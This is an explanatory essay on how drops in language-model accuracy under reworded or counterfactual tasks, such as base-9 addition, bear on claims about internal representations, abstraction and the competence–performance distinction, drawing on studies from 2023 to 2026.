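# What accuracy drops can show about the internal representations of language models

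## Accuracy drops and the claims about representation drawn from them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Given a question, it produces an answer. Researchers usually score a model by its accuracy, the share of a set of questions that it answers correctly. An accuracy drop is the fall in accuracy between a standard version of a task and a changed version. If a model solves 95 of 100 word problems in their familiar form and 70 after someone rewords them, the drop is 25 percentage points.

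Many researchers treat such drops as evidence about the inside of the model, often that it never learned the general idea behind the task. A score alone is weak support for that claim, and the score itself depends on how many attempts the model gets. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models (models that write out their working before they answer) 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest model solved 8% of the problems at the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. On base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, it solved none within 32 attempts. Its first-attempt scores were low on both tasks, but random guessing would rarely produce the right three-digit sum, so the model probably had some method for addition that often failed.

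### What happens between question and answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière 2024) describes for non-specialists. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads draw information from earlier tokens into the current one, giving more weight to some tokens than to others, and further units transform the result. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. The model uses the final activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. GPT-3 (2020) had 96 layers with 96 attention heads in each. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the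 probability of the token that actually came next in a huge body of text, but it doesn't specify how the network should do tasks such as adding two numbers.

The mechanism is whatever internal computation produces the model's answers. An internal representation is a state inside the model, usually a pattern of activations, that carries information about something and that later computation can use. An abstraction is a representation or procedure that depends only on the features that matter to a task, so it applies to every surface form the task can take.

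"Representation" has several meanings. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that machine learning practice applies the word to almost any state between input and output. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the usages of several fields into three levels. At the loosest level, a state only has to carry information. The signals leaving the retina, for instance, carry information about which object a person is looking at, although the brain has to process them much further before a simple decoder could identify the object. The middle level also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or to be in a format that later processing could use. The strictest level requires the system to actually use it. The definition above belongs to the middle level, so a usable state can count as a representation even if the system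 never uses it.

Yetman takes an exact meaning for "carries information" from information theory. The mutual information between an internal state R and a feature z is I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z|R), where H(z) measures the uncertainty about z and H(z|R) measures the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If half of all prompts ask for a sum in base 10 and half in base 9, the uncertainty about the base is one bit. A state that always differs between the two kinds of prompt carries the whole bit, and a state unrelated to the base carries none.

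### One sum in two bases

Take 27 + 62. In ordinary base 10 the answer is 89. In base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and the second column counts nines, the answer is 100. (There, 27 stands for twenty-five and 62 for fifty-six. They make eighty-one, which is nine nines.)

A general addition procedure would treat the base, b, as a setting. It works from right to left, adding the two digits in each column and any carry. If the total is below b, it writes the total down; otherwise it subtracts b, writes what is left and carries 1. For 27 + 62 in base 10, the columns add up to 9 and 8, so the answer is 89. In base 9, the right-hand column adds up to 9, so the procedure writes 0 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is also 9, so it writes 0 and carries 1 again, giving 100.

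A store of base-10 sums instead looks up its entry for 27 + 62 and returns 89. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough for a network with billions of parameters to store, so a store could reach perfect accuracy on ordinary two-digit addition. If asked for the same sum in base 9, it would still return 89, which is not a valid base-9 numeral. Scores on two-digit sums in base 10 therefore couldn't distinguish the store from the procedure, but scores in base 9 could, because the procedure would get every sum right while the store would fail whenever a sum needs a carry.

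A base-9 test can't settle the matter, because those two candidates are not the only ones. A model can also translate into base 10, add there and translate back. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reproduces a reasoning model's working that does this for 66 + 50 in base 7: 48 + 35 is 83, which in base 7 is 146. Or a model can take the ordinary sum and adjust it. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) showed models a few sums that were each one too high (1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5). They found that the models worked out the ordinary sum and then added one, and that the machinery behind this extra step also took part in base-8 addition. For 27 + 62 in base 9, the adjustment would be to add 11 to 89, with 1 for the carry out of the units column and 10 for the carry out of the next. So a right answer in base 9 does not establish the general procedure, and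 a wrong one does not establish the store, since a model that translates between bases can make a mistake in the translation.

Newer models also have less trouble with unfamiliar bases than the models of 2023 did. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini, both OpenAI models from 2024, solved every problem in an experiment on non-decimal bases. Multiplication is harder, though. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, an average of 40% of base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts.

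### Two kinds of change

Researchers produce accuracy drops by changing a task in one of two ways, and the results do not mean the same thing.

An answer-preserving change leaves either the correct answer or the method for reaching it the same. Examples include rewording "27 + 62 =" as "What do 27 and 62 come to?" and replacing the apples in a word problem with pears. Changing the numbers in a word problem also counts, because the method stays the same. When a model fails after such a change, its computation depends on features irrelevant to the task at some point between question and answer, but the failure does not show where.

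A counterfactual task changes one default rule, so that the general method still applies but the answers change. The term comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), whose tasks include addition in base 9. A model fails such a task if it answers as though the default rule still held. Counterfactual tasks therefore detect a failure to respond to a relevant change, unlike answer-preserving changes, which detect responses to irrelevant ones.

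A model that had learned to add column by column, always carrying at ten, could add numbers of any length, including numbers it had never seen, however the question was worded. By any reasonable standard, it would have an abstraction of base-10 addition. It would pass every answer-preserving test, but it would fail every base-9 sum with a carry, just as a model that had only memorised sums would. Failure in base 9 is therefore evidence that a model lacks an addition procedure in which the base can vary, or that the instruction about the base had no effect. It is much weaker evidence that the model has no procedure for addition.

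### Four claims that a drop might support

Suppose a model does badly in base 9. The relevant variable is the base, and there are at least four things one might conclude.

1. The model does not represent the variable. No internal state carries usable information about which base the prompt specified, so the model answers 89 to both versions.
2. The model represents the variable but does not use it. Some layer holds the base in readable form, but the part of the network that computes the sum takes nothing from it. The answer is again 89.
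3. The model uses the variable together with surface features. The base affects the answer, and so does something irrelevant, such as how common the two numbers are in ordinary text. The model gets some base-9 sums right and others wrong.
4. The model uses the variable correctly but fails at another step. It carries at nine, as it should, and then loses the first carry and writes 80.

The first two claims are different, but they predict the same wrong answer, so counting errors on this sum cannot distinguish them. Baker and colleagues allow for a state that holds highly relevant information in an easily readable format but has no effect on behaviour. A model with such a state might need only a little further training to get base 9 right, while a model with no information about the base would have more to learn.

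Failure at another step can lower accuracy a lot, which makes it easy to overlook. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. In 87.9% of its errors, Claude Opus 4.1 had either shifted one number sideways against the other or carried wrongly in a borderline column, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. The carrying errors looked independent of one another. If each borderline column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that handled 98% of these columns correctly would therefore get about a third of the sums with 20 of them wrong. This error pattern fits a mostly sound method with occasional slips far better than it fits a store of memorised answers, though it does not prove that the models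 use the schoolbook procedure.

Yetman gives a more general reason to distinguish having a representation from using it successfully. A person who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time, but it would be odd to conclude that they have no map. In other cases, the representation itself is wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that gives a wrong label because an internal state marks two different inputs as the same. The counterpart in arithmetic would be a state that normally tracks the base but is set to ten when the prompt specifies base nine. None of the four claims fits this case neatly, but the closest is probably failure at another step, here the one that sets the variable.

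Much of the dispute over accuracy drops comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. For example, a paper reports that new wording lowers accuracy, which shows that surface features influence the output, and then concludes in its discussion section that the model has no abstraction. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), citing work by Deng and colleagues, attributes models' difficulty with middle digits to "superficial pattern-matching rather than arithmetic algorithms". That may be right, but difficulty with middle digits would not be enough to show it, because a model that ran a proper algorithm and dropped carries would also get middle digits wrong. People also make the opposite mistake when they find the number base somewhere in the activations and conclude that the model can add in any base.

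### Competence, performance and looking inside

Linguists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. People misspeak, break off and lose their way in long sentences, and nobody infers that they do not know their own language. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on actual occasions. One of Chomsky's examples is a sentence about "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most readers stumble over it, but with pencil and paper they can easily work out that the students recognised the boy and the boy pointed out the man. They already know every rule needed to understand it. On Chomsky's account, they run short of memory because each clause interrupts another that they have to keep open.

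Outside linguistics, competence is the internal capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, and performance is how well behaviour meets that standard on a given occasion. Accuracy measures performance. Chomsky thought performance was evidence about competence but could not directly reflect it, because memory, attention and error always affect performance too. Among the models described by the four claims, one that does not represent the base at all clearly lacks the competence for base-9 addition, and one that carries at nine and then drops a digit seems to have it. It is less clear whether a model that represents the base but never uses it has the competence. It is also disputed whether the distinction applies to machines at all.

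Researchers can read and alter every internal state of a language model, which they can't do with a human speaker. For example, they can train a probe, a small predictor, to read a quantity from the model's activations, such as the base a prompt specified. If the probe predicts the base correctly on new prompts, the activations probably carry that information. Millière warns that the model may still not use it, and that a powerful probe may have inferred the answer from other cues.

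Activation patching tests whether a model uses a representation. Researchers copy internal activations from one run into another and see whether the output changes. Ye and colleagues did this with Google's Gemma-2, which had learned from examples to add one to every sum and did so 86% of the time. When they replaced the output of six attention heads with the output of the same heads during ordinary addition, that figure fell to zero and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the output of six random heads made little difference.

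Researchers disagree about what an accuracy drop means, and they hold four main views. The first is that a drop shows the model lacks the abstraction or has only a narrow form of it. The second is that a model can have the abstraction and fail to show it. The third, more sceptical view is that behaviour, good or bad, cannot identify the mechanism behind it. Accuracy on the changed task often stays well above chance, and researchers who hold the fourth view take this as a sign of partial abstraction.

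## The view that a drop reveals a missing or narrow abstraction

Someone who understands addition, and hasn't just memorised sums, should be able to add in base 9 once they know what base 9 is. Researchers who hold this view apply the same standard to language models. If a model adds well in base 10 and badly in base 9, they conclude that whatever produces its base-10 answers only works in base 10. Some conclude that the model has no abstraction at all.

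Wu and colleagues used this standard to predict that a model with a general procedure for a task should do about equally well on the default and counterfactual versions, while one whose procedure only fits the default should do worse on the counterfactual. They changed the rules of each task instead of just writing new problems, because models train on so much web text that a seemingly new problem may already be in their training data.

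### Eleven tasks with one rule changed

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an output y. The subscript w stands for the conditions under which the task takes place. They call these conditions a world model, though elsewhere in AI the phrase usually means a system's internal model of its surroundings. If f is addition and x is 27 + 62, then y is 89 when w specifies base 10 and 100 when w specifies base 9. Most tests of language models keep w at its default and vary x, but Wu and colleagues varied w.

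They did this for 11 tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- predicting what a program will output
- writing programs
- finding the subject and main verb of a sentence
- judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises
- locating objects from compass directions
- drawing objects with code
- finding finger positions for guitar and ukulele chords
- recalling notes from famous melodies
- judging whether chess openings are legal
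- playing the card game SET

They gave both versions of the tasks to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, with and without the instruction to think step by step.

A model might fail only because it ignored the instruction about the changed rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues paired each task with a much simpler question that has different answers under the two rules. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 28 is 29 in base 10 but 30 in base 9, so a model that answers 30 has taken the base into account. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on six of the tasks with step-by-step prompting, and on the matching comprehension checks.

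| Task | Changed rule | Default (%) | Changed (%) | Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting program output | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects | Compass turned by 90 degrees | 98.0 | 24.0 | 100.0 |
| Legality of chess openings | Knights and bishops swap squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
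| SET | Rule for one attribute inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

In the chess test, GPT-4 always correctly located the knights and bishops in their new positions, but it was only slightly better than guessing, which would score 50%, at distinguishing legal openings from illegal ones.

High scores on the checks make it less likely that GPT-4 had missed the changed rule, but they don't rule it out. The addition check was a separate prompt, so a model might apply base 9 when it counts and lose track of it when it adds. Weaker models often failed the checks. Claude passed 47.5% of them in base 9, and its accuracy on step-by-step addition fell from 98.7% in base 10 to 0.9% in base 9. Wu and colleagues accept that poor comprehension makes such results harder to interpret, but they think gaps this large still suggest that the models rely on procedures that work only under the default conditions.

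### Why narrow fits better than missing

The prediction assumes that both versions are equally hard, and Wu and colleagues admit that they couldn't always arrange this. For example, base 11 has one more digit to keep track of than base 10. Musicians often recall a tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

One of their comparisons mostly avoids this problem. Base 8 should be about as hard as base 9 for a general procedure, but base 8 is more common in text, partly because programmers use it. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 82.3% of the sums right in base 8 and only 23.4% in base 9. It's hard to see why the accuracy of a procedure that treats the base as a setting would depend on how often people write about that base. Step-by-step prompting also lowered the base-8 score to 60.2%, which is odd if GPT-4 had been using a procedure that it could write out.

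Familiarity seemed to help on other tasks as well. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on "drop D", which many guitarists use. On the logic problems, all four models were right more often when more of the premises were true in the real world, although their truth doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows from them.

It is less clear that the models were reciting memorised sums. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation, because a stored answer doesn't get harder to retrieve when the numbers get longer. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 can't have seen more than a small share of those sums in training. It more likely had a procedure for addition that worked well in base 10 and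 badly in other bases, which would make its abstraction narrow rather than missing.

Including worked sums in the prompt helped a lot. With 16 of them, GPT-4 reached 88.4% accuracy in base 9, against 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues point out that the improvement was levelling off by then, so more examples probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' ability rests "at least in part" on behaviour specific to the default conditions. On most tasks, accuracy under the changed rule stayed above chance, and models that did better on the default version usually did better on the changed one too. Wu and colleagues therefore think that a model can reason and recite at the same time, in varying proportions.

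### Evidence from newer models

The models in that experiment are now more than three years old, and no one seems to have rerun all 11 tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closest in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, where they gave the arithmetic problems to seven newer models as part of a larger set. GPT-5 scored 82.7 out of 100 for its final answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4. But Yang and colleagues told the models which quantities in each problem affect which others, and they didn't report a matching score for base 10, so their results can't show whether accuracy still drops, or by how much.

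Other tests suggest that the drop has shrunk for easy problems but persists for harder ones. As mentioned above, GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in one experiment with non-decimal bases. The eight reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested solved every base-10 addition problem, up to ten digits, within 32 attempts. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest of their four combinations of base and operation, even though the prompt explained how to carry in base 7. Within 32 attempts, one 7-billion-parameter model failed to solve 6% of the three-digit multiplication problems and 74% of the four-digit ones.

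*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) extends the idea from rules to facts by comparing models' answers about ordinary databases with their answers about databases whose contents contradict familiar facts. When a question only required looking up an entry, GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both, so it could evidently read the altered data. On the questions that needed the longest reasoning, its accuracy fell from 77% on the ordinary databases to 58% on the altered ones. The paper's explanation is that models fall back on what they already know when the reasoning gets harder.

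*MatheMagic* (2025) measures this fallback more directly. It changes the rules of arithmetic and counts how often a model gives the answer that would be right under the ordinary rules. Weaker models kept giving that answer even after many examples of the new rule, and the strongest models also gave it, but less often. We would expect this mistake from a model whose procedure is tied to the ordinary rules, but a model that represents the new rule and fails to use it would make the same mistake.

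In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues use elementary-school problems with slightly altered conditions to ask whether models are reciting solutions from their training data. Wu and colleagues ask almost the same question in their title, so the first view has clearly lasted longer than the models that prompted it.

### From wrong answers to missing machinery

Some researchers draw more specific conclusions about what models lack. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) asked seven models 40 yes-or-no questions about who did what to whom. For one question, they gave the models the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. Each model answered every question six times, three times freely and three times when told to use one word.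 The researchers also put the questions to 400 people.

Taken together, the models did no better than chance, while the people were mostly right and 51 made no mistakes. The models also changed their answers more often than the people did when a question was repeated. Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models don't understand language as people do. They suggest this may be because the models lack a "compositional operator", an internal operation that combines the meanings of words according to the grammar of the sentence. Such an operator would assign the same roles to Mary and Lucy in "Mary deceived Lucy" and "Lucy was deceived by Mary".

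That last suggestion goes beyond the models' behaviour to what is inside them. The experiment measured accuracy and consistency but didn't test separately for the operator. The group average also hides large differences between models. ChatGPT-4 was right 83% of the time, Llama 2 and Falcon 66%, and at least one model did worse than chance. If language models in general lack the operator, something else must explain why ChatGPT-4 did so well on questions that seem to need it. Shortcuts might be enough for yes-or-no questions, but Dentella and colleagues don't identify any.

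Asking the models to answer in one word also made them more accurate, although it made no clear difference to people. If the models were missing an operator, we wouldn't obviously expect this improvement. The scoring may partly explain it, because in the one-word condition the researchers marked only the first relevant part of the answer and ignored any later contradictions.

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking why exams work for people. An exam covers only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but it works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time.

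"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct interpretation. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions S such that, if f is an interpretation a human might have and f agrees with f* on all of S, then f = f*. This means no human could answer all of these questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f* on the keystone set but disagrees elsewhere. (The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades with nothing behind them.) If models can do this, a good exam result could show that a person understands a concept without showing that a model does.

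Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but did much worse at applying the concepts they had just defined correctly. GPT-4o failed 38% of the time when producing an example and 35% of the time when editing one. It was wrong about a quarter of the time when judging whether something was an example, compared with half the time for random guessing. In one case, it correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out", and then correctly denied that the two words rhyme.

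A correct definition may be a weak test of understanding, even for a person, so Mancoridis and colleagues also looked at cases where a model had given the right definition and classified four examples correctly. The model then got ten more questions right in only 40% of those cases, compared with 19% after a correct definition alone.

A consistent misconception could explain the failures described so far. To test for inconsistency, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate prompt whether its output was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini in 1%, compared with 50% for random answers. The researchers conclude that models "contain conflicting representations of the same idea".

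The test doesn't establish that conclusion. The results show that a model's examples and its judgments of them are sometimes inconsistent. Two conflicting representations could cause this, but so could a single sound representation that the writing process doesn't always follow. A person who knows what a haiku is can miscount the syllables while writing one and notice the mistake later.

The scores for individual models don't fit the explanation very well either. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 contradicted themselves in almost a third of cases, but none of the other seven models in this test did so in more than 9%. In another test, models wrote follow-ups to exam questions they had answered correctly, then answered the follow-ups and marked their own answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had two of the three lowest failure rates there, while Gemini 2.0, which rarely contradicted itself in the first test,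 had the highest. If conflicting representations caused both kinds of failure, one would expect the same models to do badly on both tests.

### How much a drop should count

A drop doesn't prove that an abstraction is missing, but it can make this more probable. How much more depends on two things: how likely the drop would be if the abstraction were absent, and how likely it would be if the abstraction were present. Bayes' rule combines them:

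P(absent | drop) = P(drop | absent) × P(absent) / [P(drop | absent) × P(absent) + P(drop | present) × P(present)]

A drop is strong evidence that a model lacks an abstraction only if the drop would be unlikely in a model that has it. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but suppose for illustration that the model seems equally likely to have or lack the abstraction before the test, and that a drop is 95% likely if it lacks it. If a drop is only 10% likely when the abstraction is present, the probability of absence after a drop is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 90%. If a drop is 60% likely when the abstraction is present, that probability falls to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.30), or about 61%.

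Most disagreements about particular experiments are therefore about P(drop | present), the probability that accuracy would drop even if the model had the abstraction. This probability rises with anything else that could make a capable model fail, such as a harder task, a confusing instruction or an unfamiliar answer format. For example, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports that the well-known drop from adding irrelevant details to school maths problems shrank drastically when ambiguous problems were excluded. Wu and colleagues' comprehension checks and attempts to match difficulty can be seen as ways of lowering this probability.

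The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If someone initially puts the chance that the abstraction is absent at only 20%, the same two cases raise it to about 70% and 28%. So two people can agree on everything about an experiment and still disagree about how likely it is that the model lacks the abstraction.

More drops strengthen the evidence that an abstraction is absent only if they are independent. In the weaker case, a second independent drop would raise the probability of absence from 61% to about 71%. It would be wrong to combine all 11 of Wu and colleagues' tasks in this way, because they involve different abstractions and a single cause, such as trouble with unusual instructions, could lower the scores on many of them at once.

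How much a drop shows depends on which abstraction is supposed to be absent. If the question is whether a model has an abstraction of base-10 addition, a drop in base 9 is about as likely whether or not it does, because a model that always carries at ten would fail there too. The probability therefore stays at 50%. The drop is much stronger evidence that the model lacks a procedure in which the base can vary, so the evidence from Wu and colleagues supports "narrow" more than "missing".

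### The argument from parsimony

Whenever a model fails, one can say that it has the abstraction but something prevented it from using it. Wu and colleagues concede that they can never rule out a better prompt that would close the gap. They think one is unlikely, because the gap appeared across tasks with very different prompts and persisted when they added examples.

The more general reply appeals to parsimony. Suppose a model gets base-9 sums wrong whatever the prompt, the answer format, or the number of examples and attempts. A base-10 procedure is enough to explain both its right answers in base 10 and its wrong answers in base 9. Claiming that the model also has a general addition procedure, which some obstacle always blocks, adds two parts to the explanation and predicts nothing new. There is therefore no reason to believe that a model has an abstraction if it never affects the model's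 answers under any condition.

Dentella and colleagues make the related argument that once researchers credit a model with competence, they can only speculate about why it fails unless they have a theory of the causes. Such a theory exists for people, because memory limits and distraction explain slips like the one in Chomsky's example. Dentella and colleagues see no comparably simple explanation for systematic errors in models. The linguist Roni Katzir denies that models have any gap between competence and performance.

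This is a good argument against an abstraction that never shows in the model's behavior, but it is weaker against one that shows sometimes, which is more common. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% with 16 examples, so either it already had most of what it needed or it learned it from the examples. The higher score can't rule out the second possibility.

Parsimony also can't settle whether a model has the abstraction from behaviour alone. If researchers found an internal state that tracked the base, and could change the model's sums in the expected way by altering that state, the abstraction would explain something even if no prompt had ever brought it out.

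## The view that a model can have an abstraction and fail to show it

A model needs more than an addition procedure to get a base-9 sum right. It has to work out from the prompt which base to use, have enough computation to finish the sum, and write the answer in a form that the scoring accepts. Researchers who hold this view think the drop in accuracy often comes from failing to meet these other requirements. If they are right, a model can have the abstraction that a changed task requires and still fail the task.

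### Why one failure has several possible causes

The first view depends on the assumption that a model with the abstraction would have got the changed problem right. That only follows if everything else works too. Write C for the competence, A₁ to Aₙ for the other conditions that success requires, and S for success. The conditional that actually holds is

(C and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) → S

If the model fails, at least one item in the brackets must be false, but it needn't be C. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about experiments in 1906. A physicist who tests a hypothesis also relies on assumptions about the instruments and on other parts of physics, so a failed prediction counts against the hypothesis and everything else used to make the prediction, taken together.

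Comparing a standard task with a changed version removes some of this uncertainty, because many of the other conditions are the same in both, but it doesn't help if the change disturbs one of them. Suppose a model has a flawless addition procedure but answers correctly only when four other conditions also hold, each independently on 99% of questions. It will score about 96%. If a new wording lowers one of those figures to 70%, the score will fall by 28 points to 68%, even though the addition procedure hasn't changed.

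*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) treats the argument from failure as an inference to the best explanation. A failure suggests that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation is consistent with the model having it. The paper's example is the trouble that language models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Its mistake is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. People also make mistakes that don't reveal missing knowledge. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

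Researchers already accept that a model can score well on a test without having the competence it is meant to measure, for instance by memorising the test. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers are much less ready to accept that a model can have the competence and still score poorly.

### Infants and a chimpanzee

Psychologists who study infants and animals have faced this problem for decades, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends their methods for testing machines. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about what will happen to them, which could mean that they don't know unsupported objects fall or just that they have poor control of their hands. So psychologists showed infants puppet shows, which they only had to watch. Some objects rested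 on a surface and others floated in mid-air, and the infants looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Firestone takes this to mean that infants know about gravity even while they are dropping their toys.

The same approach can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't start speaking English, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but he had a far smaller vocabulary than children with similar experience and never picked up the grammar. Since he didn't acquire language even when he didn't need to speak, it became more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for it.

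Firestone calls comparisons like these "species-fair". The article is mainly about image classifiers, for which a fair comparison might mean putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while a classifier may receive the whole picture in equal detail. A classifier also often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas people can usually answer as they like.

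This view assumes that researchers can separate the obstacle from the competence, but Overmark (2025) argues in *Competence and performance revised* that they can't always do so. Some performance factors only affect whether a child can show what they know during the test, while others affect what the child goes on to learn. Overmark's example is how children work out what speakers mean, which may shape how they come to understand other people's minds. Such a factor helps explain the competence, so researchers can't treat it as noise.

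Splitting words into tokens hides their letters from a language model during training as well as during a test, so the model may have learned less about spelling. A researcher could give the model the letters one by one in the test, but that wouldn't fill any gap left by training.

### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

Millière and Rathkopf think competence should be judged under fair testing conditions, in which nothing outside the competence interferes with performance. They also exclude conditions in which a model succeeds by luck, such as a test whose right answers happen to be very common words. They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent language model fail.

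An auxiliary task demand is an ability that a test requires but that is conceptually independent of the competence the test is meant to measure. Needing it must also make performance worse. A demand is different from difficulty. Hu and Frank (2024) explain in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but turning the same sums into word problems changes its demands.

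It can be hard to say whether a task's demand is independent of the competence being tested. Choosing between "1" and "2" clearly has nothing to do with grammar, but keeping track of an unfamiliar rule is arguably part of what a base-9 test is supposed to measure. Researchers have similarly disagreed about whether counting is a separate demand in puzzles that use a reordered alphabet.

A limit on computation means that the model lacks the resources to do the task itself. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and theorists have shown that this isn't enough to solve many problems that need a long series of steps. If the model writes out its steps, it can use the earlier ones in the later ones.

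Millière and Rathkopf give an example from an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before it answers, without writing anything. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was "too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the missing word, but after more repetitions, with no new information, it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. This is only one sentence, but it shows how more computation alone can turn a failure into a success.

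Mechanistic interference occurs when a model has a mechanism that would give the right answer, but another mechanism disrupts it. In base 9, for example, the memorised base-10 answer "89" might override a correctly computed "100". Researchers have found memorised answers interfering with a general method in small networks trained on modular addition.

One could object that a competence is just fragile if another mechanism can interfere with it in this way. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the general mechanism exists and that researchers can isolate it from the interfering one. This reply is reasonable when researchers have isolated it, but accuracy scores alone can't show that there are two mechanisms. Anyone who only wants to know whether the model will add correctly can still call the competence fragile.

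### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

We can test whether a model can tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied" by asking it which sentence is better, or by calculating the probability it assigns to each and checking whether the grammatical one is more probable. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared these methods. Asking requires the model to interpret the prompt correctly and report a judgment about language, while comparing probabilities requires neither.

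Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible ending ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judge sentences one at a time, and compare sentences in pairs. For each task, the researchers read the models' probabilities directly and also tried three prompts that asked for a judgment.

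Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The answers to the prompts matched the probabilities less closely as the prompts and tasks moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that when a model's answer to a prompt misses a grammatical distinction, researchers can't be sure that the model lacks it.

Reading probabilities isn't always better than prompting, though. When Hu and Levy had GPT-3.5 compare Chinese sentences, accuracy was about 60% from the probabilities and 80% from the prompts. They suggest that a model trained mainly for English may do better if it sees some Chinese text first. Probabilities also depend on auxiliary factors, such as a sentence's length and how common its words are, but these are easier to control. Lappin (2026) describes a score in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that corrects for both by subtracting the log probability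 of the individual words from that of the sentence, then dividing by the sentence's length. Comparing two sentences that differ in only one word also avoids most of the problem.

If the demands of a test hide a model's competence, they should matter most for weaker models, as they do for young children. Hu and Frank tested this prediction on 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model for a judgment with reading its probabilities directly. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model write an answer with checking which of several given answers it assigned the highest probability. In one of these problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

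They called the difference between the two methods the demand gap. For tasks scored by accuracy, they measured it in log odds:

gap = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is the accuracy with the less demanding method and p₂ is the accuracy with the more demanding one. If p₁ is 80% and p₂ is 60%, the gap is 1.39 − 0.41, or about 0.98.

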